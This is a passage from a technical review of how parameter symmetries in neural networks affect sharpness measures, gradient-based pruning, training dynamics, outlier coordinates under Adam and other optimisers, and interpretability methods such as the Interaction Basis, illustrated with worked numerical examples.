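Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures each weight's change relative to the weight's size. In the two-weight network, the allowed changes multiply w₁ by 1 + a and w₂ by 1 + b, where a² + b² is at most ρ². The product becomes (1 + a)(1 + b) at every solution, so adaptive sharpness is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). With ρ = 0.1, the largest rise in loss is 0.0214. Rescaling a neuron or a layer also leaves Petzka and colleagues' relative sharpness unchanged.

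Neither measure was designed for the basis changes inside attention heads. For example, suppose a network's output depends on two weight vectors u and v only through u·v, and the loss is (u·v − 1)². At u = v = (1, 0), adaptive sharpness is about 2ρ². Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives u = v = (0.71, 0.71), which leaves the dot product unchanged but reduces adaptive sharpness to about ρ². Ordinary sharpness is the same at both points because rotation preserves distances. The correction for rescaling therefore makes adaptive sharpness depend on the choice of axes.

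Da Silva and colleagues suspect that this is why Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that adaptive sharpness gave inconsistent results for transformers. Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats each orbit as a single point:

1. Choose a way of measuring small weight changes that gives the same length anywhere on an orbit. In the two-weight network, one choice is to add up the squares of the relative changes in w₁ and w₂.
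2. Discard the part of each change that runs along the orbit. What remains here is to change both weights by the same percentage.
3. Follow the shortest paths under this measure, which are usually curved. Here both weights grow or shrink exponentially by the same factor.
4. Take the largest rise in loss within distance ρ along these paths.

With ρ = 0.1, the result is 0.0231 at every solution. Replacing the curved paths with straight lines recovers adaptive sharpness, which is 0.0214. For attention heads, the measure of length uses the weight matrices themselves, so it is invariant under all of GL(k). This measure requires full-rank matrices, so da Silva and colleagues add a small constant in case a trained matrix is not full rank.

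They report a stronger correlation with generalisation than any they had seen before, on both large vision transformers and language models. They found that they had to account for the curvature of the paths to obtain it. This is good evidence that symmetry obscured the earlier comparisons, but it doesn't establish that flatness causes good generalisation.

The sharpness of a function also depends on which invariant measure of length is chosen. Da Silva and colleagues use two, both of which give equivalent weights the same sharpness. In the two-weight network, changing the target from x to 3x makes the sharpness nine times as high under the first measure, while under the second it is 0.0200 for both targets. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) offers theoretical support for the general approach, with proofs that link flatness on the space of orbits to generalisation.

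### Gradient rankings that change while predictions don't

Gradients, like sharpness, can differ between settings that compute the same function. The settings (1, 2) and (20, 0.1) both compute 2x, but the gradient of the loss above is (4, 2) at the first and (0.2, 40) at the second. Judged by gradient size, the first weight appears more important at (1, 2), and the second appears more important at (20, 0.1).

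Engineers use gradient sizes to decide which attention heads to prune (remove), and some private training methods use them to determine which examples' gradients to clip (shrink). Kim tested how much these decisions depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights a model has. In each test, Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a trained model's heads, such as W_Q and W_K, by reciprocal factors and compared the decisions before and after.

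The main set of tests covered 66 attention layers in text classifiers. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still among the top three after rescaling. This is little better than chance, since two random sets of three heads out of twelve would have 0.75 heads in common on average. The clipping decision changed for a median of 20.8% of examples, and for half of the examples in the worst case.

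Kim then pruned the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients across whole models. In one sentiment classifier, two equivalent sets of weights gave lists of heads to prune that differed in 4 of 22 heads. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing. None of the 14 pairs of lists in this experiment was more similar than this one, so even a small difference in which heads are pruned can determine whether the model works. Recomputing the gradients after each round of pruning didn't help either. In one such test, the final accuracies still differed by 13.48 percentage points.

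No ranking of the heads by score is reliable, because every ranking occurs at some parameter setting on the same orbit. If rescaling multiplies one of a head's gradients by c and divides the other by c, the head's squared score is ac² + b/c², where a and b are the squared sizes of the original gradients. This has no upper limit, so we can take the heads in any order and choose c for each one so that its score exceeds the previous head's.

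The rescalings in many of these tests were larger than the imbalances in ordinary models. In eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. Mild rescalings disturbed the rankings less. Over 324 tests on one classifier, the average overlap of the top three was 79% under mild rescaling and 51% under aggressive rescaling. But mild rescaling still produced an accuracy gap of 17.89 points on one task. Some compression tools also rescale paired matrices before pruning.

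Several remedies gave identical decisions in every comparison of the 66 layers:

- Remove each head in turn and measure the effect on the output.
- Multiply the size of each gradient by the size of its weights. At both (1, 2) and (20, 0.1), this gives 4 for each weight.
- Rescale each pair of matrices to equal size before computing gradients.

The last two remedies handle only scalings, so Kim also derives a score that is invariant under any change of basis. None of these methods guarantees a good pruning decision. For example, balancing the matrices ensures that the same heads are always pruned from equivalent models, but removing those heads can still reduce accuracy.

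### From perpendicular gradients to conserved quantities

The loss is constant on an orbit, so it has no slope along it. For the scaling (cw₁, w₂/c), the direction of movement at c = 1 is (w₁, −w₂), and the gradient (g₁, g₂) must satisfy

w₁g₁ − w₂g₂ = 0.

At (1, 2), for example, this is 1·4 − 2·2 = 0. The same argument works for any continuous symmetry of the loss, whatever the data.

Gradient flow is an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, in which the weights move in the direction −g. Under gradient flow, Q = w₁² − w₂² changes at the rate −2(w₁g₁ − w₂g₂), which is zero, so the weights move along a curve of constant Q, a hyperbola that crosses the orbits. The table gives the corresponding quantities for other symmetries, where G₁ and G₂ are the gradients with respect to W₁ and W₂.

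| Symmetry | Condition on the gradient | Constant under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one number to a set of weights, as before a softmax | Its entries add up to zero | Sum of the weights |
| Scaling a weight row before batch norm | Perpendicular to the row | Length of the row |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Equal dot products with the incoming and outgoing weights | Squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights |
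| Changing basis between an encoder W₁ and decoder W₂ | W₁G₁ᵀ = G₂ᵀW₂ | W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ |

The last entry is a symmetric k-by-k matrix, which contains k(k + 1)/2 separate numbers. GL(k) has k² dimensions, so there are fewer conserved numbers than directions of symmetry. A code of width 64 has 2,080 conserved numbers and 4,096 directions of symmetry. The directions without a conserved number belong to rotations, which restrict the direction of movement at each moment but generally don't keep any quantity constant. The usual comparison with Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries in physics, is therefore a loose one.

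Lucius Bushnaq, lead author of the behavioural loss work, argues in the post *PSA* that these quantities are "mostly boring". Knowing the energy of a ball of gas helps predict how it behaves, but networks on the same orbit all compute the same function, so Q only specifies where on the orbit the weights lie. Bushnaq expects the same of quantities that come from solution-dependent degeneracy.

That seems right about what a network has learned, but Q does affect how fast it learns. Under gradient flow, the product p = w₁w₂ changes at a rate proportional to

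w₁² + w₂² = √(Q² + 4p²).

This is 5 at (1, 2) and 400 at (20, 0.1), so the second network's function changes 80 times as fast at first. A reply to Bushnaq's post gives a similar example from practice. Its writer chose the scales that minimised the total size of the gradient and could then train networks of more than 100 layers without residual connections. The writer adds that normalisation layers have much the same effect, so the method is of little use in modern networks.

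### How real training breaks the conservation laws

Real training takes finite steps. After one step with learning rate η, the two-weight network has

Q′ = Q + η²(g₁² − g₂²).

The change in Q has no term of order η, because the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit, but it does have a term of order η². With η = 0.1, one step moves the weights from (1, 2) to (0.6, 1.8) and changes Q from −3 to −2.88. For this network, modest steps always bring Q closer to zero, because the smaller weight has the larger gradient.

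Weight decay subtracts ηλw from each weight w at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Sums, lengths and differences that would otherwise be conserved therefore decay towards zero.

Momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, leaves sums unchanged because every gradient in the average satisfies the same condition. This argument doesn't apply to lengths, because a past gradient was perpendicular to the weights at the time, not to the current weights.

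Random mini-batches don't break the conservation laws on their own, because the loss on each batch has the same symmetry and its gradient is also perpendicular to the orbit. But with finite steps, the noise contributes to g₁² and g₂². *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin et al., 2024) proves that unbalanced gradient noise drives the weights along the degenerate directions towards a unique balanced point. Weights that start on different parts of an orbit can therefore reach the same point, which would be impossible if the conservation laws held exactly.

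A team led by Daniel Kunin worked out how the conserved quantities change in realistic training, and summarises the results on the blog of the Stanford AI Lab. For a row of weights w before batch norm, the squared length at time t is

‖w(t)‖² = e^(−2λt)‖w(0)‖² + η∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−s))‖g(s)‖² ds,

where t is the number of steps multiplied by η. Weight decay gradually erases the initial length, while each gradient adds to it. For a ReLU neuron, the same formula holds with differences of squared lengths. A sum of weights before a softmax simply decays as e^(−λt), whatever the data.

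The team tested these formulas on VGG-16, an image classifier that they trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 0.1. Individual weights moved erratically, but the sums, lengths and differences followed the predicted curves almost exactly. The formulas use the gradients measured during training, so they don't predict the lengths in advance. The published comparison also sets weight decay to zero, so it tests the effect of finite steps but not the decay terms.

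### Why the norm sets the step size for scale-invariant weights

Weights whose scale a normalisation layer cancels have especially simple dynamics. If L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c, differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c.

Only the direction of w affects the function, so doubling w halves the gradient g. A step with learning rate η has length η‖g‖ and turns w by an angle of about η‖g‖/‖w‖. At the same learning rate, doubling w cuts this angle to about a quarter, so the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖².

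Without weight decay, the length can only grow. The gradient is perpendicular to w, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Suppose that the gradient has length 1 whenever ‖w‖ = 1, and let η = 0.1. After n steps, ‖w‖⁴ is about 1 + 0.02n. After 10,000 steps, the weights are 3.8 times as long as at the start, and the effective learning rate has fallen to a fourteenth of its initial value, while η stays the same. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and unrelated successive gradients, each step adds about 100 times as much to the squared length as it would without momentum.

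Weight decay first multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so the new squared length is (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖². The length stops changing when the loss from decay equals the gain from the gradient:

2ηλ‖w‖² ≈ η²‖g‖², or η‖g‖/‖w‖ ≈ √(2ηλ).

The left side of the second equation is the angle through which w turns in one step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, it is 0.0045 radians, about a quarter of a degree. This angle doesn't depend on the data or the size of the loss, because the length of w adjusts until the angle reaches this value. The formula from Kunin's team gives the same equilibrium if ‖w‖ and ‖g‖ are constant.

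Weight decay therefore sets how fast these weights change direction, but doesn't restrict which functions the network can compute. It also makes flatness harder to compare, because two networks trained with different weight decay can have weights of different lengths, and the longer weights give a smaller Hessian for the same function.

In the example above, the gap between ‖w‖⁴ and its equilibrium value shrinks by a factor of e about every 25,000 steps, so a short run may end long before reaching equilibrium. The derivation assumes plain SGD (stochastic gradient descent on mini-batches). Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size separately, generally takes steps that aren't perpendicular to w. In a pre-norm transformer, the reading matrices have no free scale, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

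### Symmetric states that trap training

The conservation laws concern continuous symmetries. Liu Ziyin has developed a theory of the effects of reflections, which include swapping two neurons and flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's weights. The weight settings that a reflection leaves unchanged form its mirror. For a swap, these are the settings in which the two neurons have identical weights, and for a sign flip, those in which the neuron's weights are all zero. In both cases, the network on the mirror is equivalent to a smaller one.

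Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves that such settings can trap training, for two reasons. First, the loss is equal on both sides of the mirror, so on the mirror it has no slope across it, and gradient descent that starts there never leaves. This also holds for each mini-batch, so mini-batch noise doesn't move the weights off the mirror. Second, moving any weights to the nearest point of the mirror reduces their sum of squares. If two neurons have incoming weights 3 and 1, replacing both by their average reduces the sum from 10 to 8. Strong enough weight decay therefore makes the total loss lower on the mirror, even if the loss on the data is higher there.

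The two-weight network shows how strong a penalty must be to set the weights to zero. Let the penalty be γ(w₁² + w₂²), added to the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The best weights satisfy w₁w₂ = 1 − γ when γ is less than 1. From γ = 1 onwards, both weights are exactly zero, and the network ignores its input. For a single weight with loss (w − 1)² + γw², however, the best value is 1/(1 + γ), which shrinks as γ grows but never reaches zero. Because the two-weight network multiplies its weights, the penalty on their squares acts like a penalty on |w₁w₂|, the kind that statisticians use to set parameters to zero.

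Gradient noise can have the same effect without any weight decay. Close to a mirror, each step multiplies the distance from it by about 1 − ηξ, where η is the learning rate and ξ is the curvature across the mirror for that mini-batch. Suppose that ξ is −3 for half the batches and 2 for the others. The average is negative, so gradient descent on the full data would move away from the mirror. With η = 0.1, the two factors are 1.3 and 0.8, whose product is 1.04, so SGD also moves away. With η = 0.3, they are 1.9 and 0.4, whose product is 0.76, so SGD converges to the mirror. A high learning rate can therefore make training settle at a point that isn't a minimum.

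Ziyin's experiments are consistent with this. When SGD factorised a matrix with noisy gradients, the solution had low rank, but it kept full rank when residual connections removed the rotation symmetry. *Symmetry Leads to Structured Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also reports that an 18-layer image classifier trained with weight decay developed blocks of neurons with similar activations, which were rare without weight decay.

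### Removing the symmetries, and what it achieves

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, propose a remedy that takes one line of code. They draw a small random vector θ₀ once, train with the loss L(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖², and use θ + θ₀ as the network's weights. This is the same as ordinary training with weight decay towards θ₀ instead of zero. In the two-weight network, the gradient is then nonzero when both weights are zero, so training can leave that state.

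The method doesn't change the parameter-function map, so every architectural symmetry remains, but it penalizes equivalent weights differently. It has no effect without weight decay, and its strength is proportional to γ times the typical size of θ₀. With a single random vector, the penalty may still be symmetric under some reflections if there are infinitely many of them, as there are with rotations. In those cases, Ziyin and colleagues also give each weight a slightly different decay rate.

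In standard training of an 18-layer image classifier, a small θ₀ made no significant difference to accuracy. The benefits appeared in tasks where collapse was already a known problem:

- A network that started with many identical neurons normally got stuck, but it trained well with the new loss.
- When a network learned ten versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, its later accuracy normally fell, but with the method it stayed about the same.
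- In a simulated walking task with changing friction, a standard reinforcement-learning method lost performance over time. With the method it did not, and weight decay alone was less effective.

Ziyin and colleagues' clearest numbers come from self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. Practitioners usually discard the last layer after training, because the layer before it gives better features. Without the method, 70% of the directions in the last layer's features were practically unused, and a classifier built on those features scored 22.2%, compared with 46.8% for the layer before. With the method, no directions were unused and the score rose to between 30.7% and 32.5%. Ziyin and colleagues say that symmetry explains about half the gap between the layers. In their figures, the gap shrank by between 39% and 47%, so most of the gap has some other cause.

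Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that networks learn by jumping between states of different symmetry, that this process matches a model's complexity to its task, and that good internal representations require symmetry. They present these as hypotheses, and the evidence is mixed. In a small network that started with nearly identical neurons, the loss dropped at about the times when pairs of neurons became different. But neurons have to become different to learn different things, so the timing doesn't show which change caused the other.

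Another experiment is more direct. When image classifiers are trained, their internal representations of images from the same class tend to become nearly identical. This happened in an ordinary 18-layer classifier, but not after Ziyin and colleagues removed the symmetries. But their method of removing them also changes what weight decay favours, so the experiment can't separate the effect of symmetry from that of weight decay. They acknowledge that symmetry may have this effect only in combination with weight decay or noise, and that the same phenomena might arise without symmetry.

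The theory also does not cover the scalings that normalisation layers cancel or the shifts that a softmax cancels. These symmetries contain no reflections, so they create no traps of this kind. The theory is largely untested on large language models, which Ziyin, Xu and Chuang leave to future work. They also warn against removing every symmetry, since a model without any may overfit, and suggest tuning how much symmetry to keep.

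## Interpreting weights and activations when coordinates are arbitrary

Weight decay and gradient noise can favour some points on an orbit over others, but the network computes the same function at all of them. Anyone explaining how a trained network works therefore has to separate the numbers that describe its function from those that only describe a choice of coordinates.

### Which numbers to read

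For a pre-norm transformer, the symmetries suggest the following procedure:

1. Fold the gain and bias of each normalisation layer into the matrices that follow it. Until then, the entries of a reading row don't show how much each coordinate counts.
2. If the model uses layer norm, move its mean subtraction into the writing matrices and output biases, as described earlier. Then subtract from each folded reading row its own average. The rows (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. After subtraction they are (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which respond in opposite ways to every normalised input.
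3. In each attention head, study the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V instead of the four separate matrices. With rotary position encoding, the first product becomes a family W_QᵀR_τW_K, with one member for each distance τ between tokens.
4. Study the hidden neurons of an MLP individually, but ignore their order. If they have a free scale, as ReLU neurons do, ignore the size of the incoming or outgoing weights on their own.
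5. Don't read meaning into a single coordinate of the residual stream without evidence that this coordinate is special.

The products in step 3 still depend on the coordinates of the stream. Rotating the stream by Q changes W_O W_V to QW_O W_V Qᵀ, which has different entries but the same singular values. Multiplying by the unembedding on the left and the embedding on the right removes this dependence too. The result is a table showing how strongly each attended token raises or lowers each logit through that head, apart from the scales that the normalisation layers set for each input.

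François and Ravera propose applying the same idea to activations. The dot product between two tokens' vectors stays the same when the stream rotates, so they sketch an attention layer whose scores depend only on these dot products. They leave testing it to future work.

### One function, two sets of readings

In a small example, a residual stream has two coordinates and an MLP has one ReLU neuron, without normalisation. The neuron's incoming weights are (1, 0), its outgoing weights are (0, 2), and the model's single logit is the second coordinate of the final stream. If the stream starts at (5, 0), the neuron's value is 5, the MLP adds (0, 10), and the logit is 10.

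If we rotate the residual stream with Q = [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6], the new incoming weights cancel Q before the activation, and the new outgoing weights reapply it afterwards. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* explains this for a general block.

| Measurement | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at the start | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Neuron's incoming weights | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
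| Neuron's value | 5 | 5 |
| Neuron's outgoing weights | (0, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| Stream at the end | (5, 10) | (−5, 10) |
| Logit's weights | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Logit | 10 | 10 |
| Logit after setting coordinate 1 of the final stream to zero | 10 | 6 |

In the original model, coordinate 1 appears to hold the input and coordinate 2 the result, and deleting coordinate 1 at the end does not lower the logit. In the rotated model, both coordinates contain a mixture of the two, and the same deletion lowers the logit by 4. An experiment on single coordinates would therefore lead to different conclusions about two models that compute the same function.

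Experimenting on directions instead of coordinates avoids this problem. Coordinate 1 of the original model corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the rotated model. Removing that direction from (−5, 10) leaves (−8, 6), and the logit is 6.4 + 3.6 = 10, as in the original.

### Outlier coordinates

Training could make some coordinates special even though the algebra permits any rotation. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers have values up to 20 times as large as those in any other coordinate. If features pointed in random directions, a feature of length L would contribute only about L/√d to each of the d coordinates.

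In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of 131,072 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The coordinates of a vector with a random direction resemble samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector of 1,280 coordinates with only one nonzero would have a kurtosis of nearly 1,280.

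The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to them. High kurtosis is thus evidence that the coordinates are special. A kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence that they aren't, because features with normally distributed values could also produce it.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. Layer norm singles out the all-ones direction and has a separate gain for each coordinate, so they replaced it with an RMS norm that has one shared gain. The model performed equally well, and the outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

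Another suspect was rounding error. Floating-point numbers lose precision when a computer adds large and small values, so it might help to keep large features in coordinates of their own. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed the loss, as described earlier, which made this unlikely for the finished model. To test whether rounding mattered during training, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the sublayers:

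- In one model, every sublayer used the same rotation. The stream's kurtosis was about 3, but the vectors had heavy tails again once the model had rotated them into the sublayers' coordinates.
- In the other, every connection to the stream had its own rotation. The stream's kurtosis was again about 3, and the vectors entering the MLPs had only small tails, mostly in early layers.

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, so a transformer doesn't need special coordinates to train well. The outliers appeared in the coordinates of the weight matrices, not those of the stream, and they were large only when all the layers shared the same coordinates. This suggested that the outliers came from Adam's use of a separate step size for each stored weight. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely remaining cause but did not claim to have proved it.

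### Why training need not share the function's symmetry

Suppose that two networks start with equivalent weights, w and Qw, where Q is a rotation. If the gradient at the first is g, the gradient at the second is Qg. One step of gradient descent takes the second network to

Qw − ηQg = Q(w − ηg),

which is the rotated version of the first network's new weights. The two networks therefore remain equivalent throughout training. Momentum and ordinary weight decay don't change this.

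If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with the same variance for every weight, all rotations of them are equally likely. All rotations of the trained model are then equally likely too, so a coordinate can be special only by chance.

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. If the gradient is (5, 0), Adam's step is (−η, 0). In the rotated network the gradient is (3, 4), so the step is (−η, −η). Rotating this step back gives (−1.4η, 0.2η), which differs from the original step in length and direction. The two networks therefore stop being equivalent after one step, even though the rotation is a symmetry of the architecture and the loss.

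Plain gradient descent commutes with symmetries of the function that are rotations, but not with rescalings or general changes of basis. That is why the two-weight network could start learning 80 times as fast at one point on an orbit as at another.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran the comparison that Elhage and colleagues had left undone. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once using Adam and once using SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. They used such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

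They describe the result as conclusive. It is strong evidence for this model, since only the optimiser and the length of training differed, but it doesn't show how Adam creates outliers, which they list as an open question. A commenter on the post suggests that outliers from Adam would persist if training continued with SGD. This seems plausible, because SGD treats all directions alike and so doesn't tend to rotate features away from the coordinate axes.

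### Optimisers that don't work coordinate by coordinate

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) concludes that outliers arise only when step sizes are large and adapt to each weight separately. Two optimisers that adapt to whole matrices, Shampoo and SOAP, produced fewer outliers than Adam and trained faster. The paper tested its remedies on models with up to seven billion parameters.

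The same paper found that removing standard normalisation layers reduced outliers, whereas Elhage and colleagues had ruled out layer norm as the cause. The two results are compatible because an RMS norm with one shared gain can't determine which coordinates become outliers, but it may affect how large they grow once Adam has favoured them.

SOAP runs Adam in a basis that it computes from the gradients. Rotating the model rotates this basis too, so the choice of stored coordinates has no effect. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this should reduce outliers. The argument concerns the matrix whose entries are the products of every pair of coordinates, summed over the data. A rotation preserves the sum of the matrix's squared entries but can move part of that sum on or off the diagonal. For example, rotating the single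 vector (5, 0) to (3, 4) keeps the sum at 625 but moves 288 of it off the diagonal. According to the paper, Adam tends to increase the diagonal part, which creates outliers, while SOAP spreads the increase over both parts. The paper studies networks that compress images, so its experiments provide little evidence about language models.

Muon, a newer optimiser, takes the gradient of a whole weight matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to one, so a gradient G = UΣVᵀ gives a step proportional to UVᵀ. A rotation Q changes the gradient to QUΣVᵀ and the step to QUVᵀ, so Muon commutes with rotations just as gradient descent does. *MALT* (2026) notes this and contrasts Muon with Adam, whose average of squared gradients depends on the basis. A rotation of the residual stream affects every layer, but *ARO* points out that one can transpose the matrices so that the same rotation multiplies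 all of them from the left.

The evidence from language models trained with Muon is encouraging but mixed:

- *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with a method called Outlier-Safe Pre-Training. It tolerated 4-bit rounding much better than a comparable model trained with Adam. But the method also changes the normalisation and adds a projection after the embedding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Muon.
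- *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared the two optimisers for fine-tuning. Models that used Muon had lower kurtosis on four benchmarks and lost less accuracy after rounding on six out of eight. On one of those six, the Muon model had slightly higher kurtosis than the Adam model, so kurtosis doesn't fully explain the difference.

Much of this research concerns compression because outliers make rounding less accurate. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a form of weight decay for the largest singular values, argues that the main directions of a weight matrix carry meaning but their extreme sizes mostly come from the optimiser. Part of its evidence is that a rotation removes outliers without any loss of performance. This shows that large values don't need to line up with a coordinate, but because rotation preserves a vector's length, it can't show whether the model needs that length.

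### Special directions and special coordinates

A model can have important directions without having important coordinates. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares activations with the residual-stream direction that corresponds to the model's own prediction. In every model it tests, the geometry of the stream is organised around this direction. On restricted sets of prompts, the part of the stream that the unembedding uses has fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands. Rotating the residual stream rotates the prediction direction too, so this kind of structure gives no reason to interpret individual coordinates.

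*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares models trained from different random seeds, ranging from a two-layer transformer to the 70-million-parameter Pythia. It proposes that their activations match after a rotation of the residual stream that can be learned from a single batch of data. Features and steering vectors (vectors added to the stream to change a model's behaviour) found in one model would then carry over to another. The weights don't match in the same way, even after a search over head orders, rotations within heads, neuron orders and neuron scales. The architecture makes matching activations possible but doesn't guarantee that two training runs will learn the same features, so the proposal is a hypothesis about training. The paper tested it only on small models.

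An outlier coordinate in an Adam-trained model is a real property of that model and may be worth studying. For any other coordinate, a useful check is to repeat the measurement along random directions. If random directions give similar results, there is no reason to single out the coordinate.

### Three sources of redundancy inside a trained network

Folding and taking products remove only architectural symmetries. Two trained weight matrices can still look complicated because some of their entries have no effect on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues, who study this solution-dependent degeneracy, start from a formula for how an output y depends on one weight. Let f be the activations entering a weight matrix W, and let p = Wf. Then

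∂y/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂pᵢ) · fⱼ.

The right side is a gradient times an activation. If either the activations or the gradients satisfy a linear equation on every training example, some changes to W have no first-order effect on the outputs.

Dependent activations are the simplest case. Suppose f₂ = 2f₁ on all the data. Then a row (3, 4) of W gives 3f₁ + 4f₂ = 11f₁, and so does the row (11, 0). Adding any multiple of (2, −1) to a row leaves its output on the data unchanged. Each row can change independently in this way, so one such equation gives as many free dimensions as W has rows. The idle direction after layer norm works the same way, except that it exists for every possible input.

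Real activations rarely satisfy such an equation exactly. If they vary by a typical amount s along some direction, changing a weight in that direction by δ changes the output by about δs and the squared error by δ²s². With s = 0.01 and an error tolerance of 0.0001, the weight can change by 1. The same change could matter on unfamiliar inputs whose activations vary more in this direction. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that weight decay reduces this risk, because it shrinks weights that don't affect the output on the training data.

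Dependent gradients occur when the later layers are insensitive to some combination of the entries of p. If they use only p₁ + p₂, for example, adding any vector to the first row of W and subtracting it from the second leaves the output unchanged. This gives as many free directions as W has columns. But if the gradient is zero only at the current weights, moving in these directions may still change the output. For example, if the output is p² and p is zero on all the data, the output's gradient with respect to p is zero, but any change to p changes the output.

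The third source is a set of ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same examples. On the data, they act like a linear layer that switches on and off as a unit, so their coordinates can mix. Suppose C adds the second neuron's value to the first's. If the inputs to the two ReLUs are (2, 3) on one example and (−1, −4) on another, applying C before the ReLUs gives (5, 3) and (−5, −4), which the ReLUs turn into (5, 3) and (0, 0). Applying C after the ReLUs gives the same results. If only one neuron fires, the order can matter, as in the sparse autoencoder earlier.

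A block of s such neurons generally has s² free dimensions, including the s rescalings that every ReLU network allows. Six neurons in blocks of three, two and one therefore have 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 free dimensions, instead of the 6 from rescaling alone. Dependent activations may already account for some of these dimensions, and counting them twice would overstate the total.

Bushnaq and colleagues extend the argument to attention heads that have identical attention patterns on the data. Two such heads can exchange parts of their values, so each pair adds 2k² free dimensions for heads of width k, or 8,192 in GPT-2 Small.

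### Why removing redundancy should simplify a network

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that for every free dimension that comes from dependent activations or matching ReLUs, one can describe the network with at least one fewer interaction. They don't prove this for dependent gradients.

When activations are dependent, we can write the redundant one in terms of the others, as in the change from (3, 4) to (11, 0). This sets its column of W to zero, giving one zero for each free dimension.

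For a block of matching ReLUs, we choose new coordinates that undo part of W. Suppose the block has weights [2 1; 1 1] and inputs (a₁, a₂). When the neurons fire, they output 2a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + a₂. Multiplying these outputs by the inverse matrix [1 −1; −1 2] gives a₁ and a₂, so each new coordinate depends on only one input. In general, a block of s neurons gains s² − s zeros in its weights, one for each free dimension beyond the rescalings.

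This step works as a description in which the whole block switches on or off together. It doesn't produce a new set of ReLU weights, because the inverse matrix has negative entries and applying it before the ReLUs would change which neurons fire.

Bushnaq and colleagues also expect redundancy to favour networks with separate modules. If two modules don't interact, a change within one can't remove a free dimension in the other, so their free dimensions add up. The network then has a lower effective parameter count than a similar one whose modules interact. This holds only if all else is equal, and some tasks may have no accurate modular solution.

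They also estimate how to combine connections of different strengths between modules. Each strength should be divided by the square root of the tolerance, and the logarithms of the results should then be added. At a tolerance of 0.0001, two connections of strength 0.1 count as much as one of strength 1.

### Constructing the Interaction Basis

The description above is awkward to compute when dependencies are only approximate. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose the Interaction Basis, a set of coordinates for each layer that removes directions with no variation or no effect on the output. For activations f, the method is:

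1. Average the products fᵢfⱼ over the data to get a matrix G.
2. Rotate to the eigenvectors of G, drop those with eigenvalue zero, and rescale the rest so that every direction varies equally.
3. In these new coordinates, compute the gradients of the network's outputs. Average the products of pairs of gradients over the data, and add up the results for all the outputs, to get a matrix M.
4. Rotate to the eigenvectors of M and drop those with eigenvalue zero.
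5. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that its size reflects its effect on the output.

Suppose that f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated, with root mean squares of 2 and 1, and the output is y = f₁ + 2f₂. Step 2 replaces them with h₁ = f₁/2 and h₂ = f₂, so y = 2h₁ + 2h₂. The gradient is (2, 2), and M is [4 4; 4 4]. M has eigenvalue 8 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so step 4 drops the second direction. The remaining coordinate is √8·(h₁ + h₂)/√2 = f₁ + 2f₂, which is the output.

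Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, would keep both f₁ and f₂ and rank f₁ first. If the weights changed so that f₂ became ten times as large and its outgoing weight a tenth as large, PCA would rank f₂ first, but the Interaction Basis would still give the same output coordinate. More generally, if M has no repeated eigenvalues, an invertible change of basis in the layer can change only the signs of the Interaction Basis coordinates.

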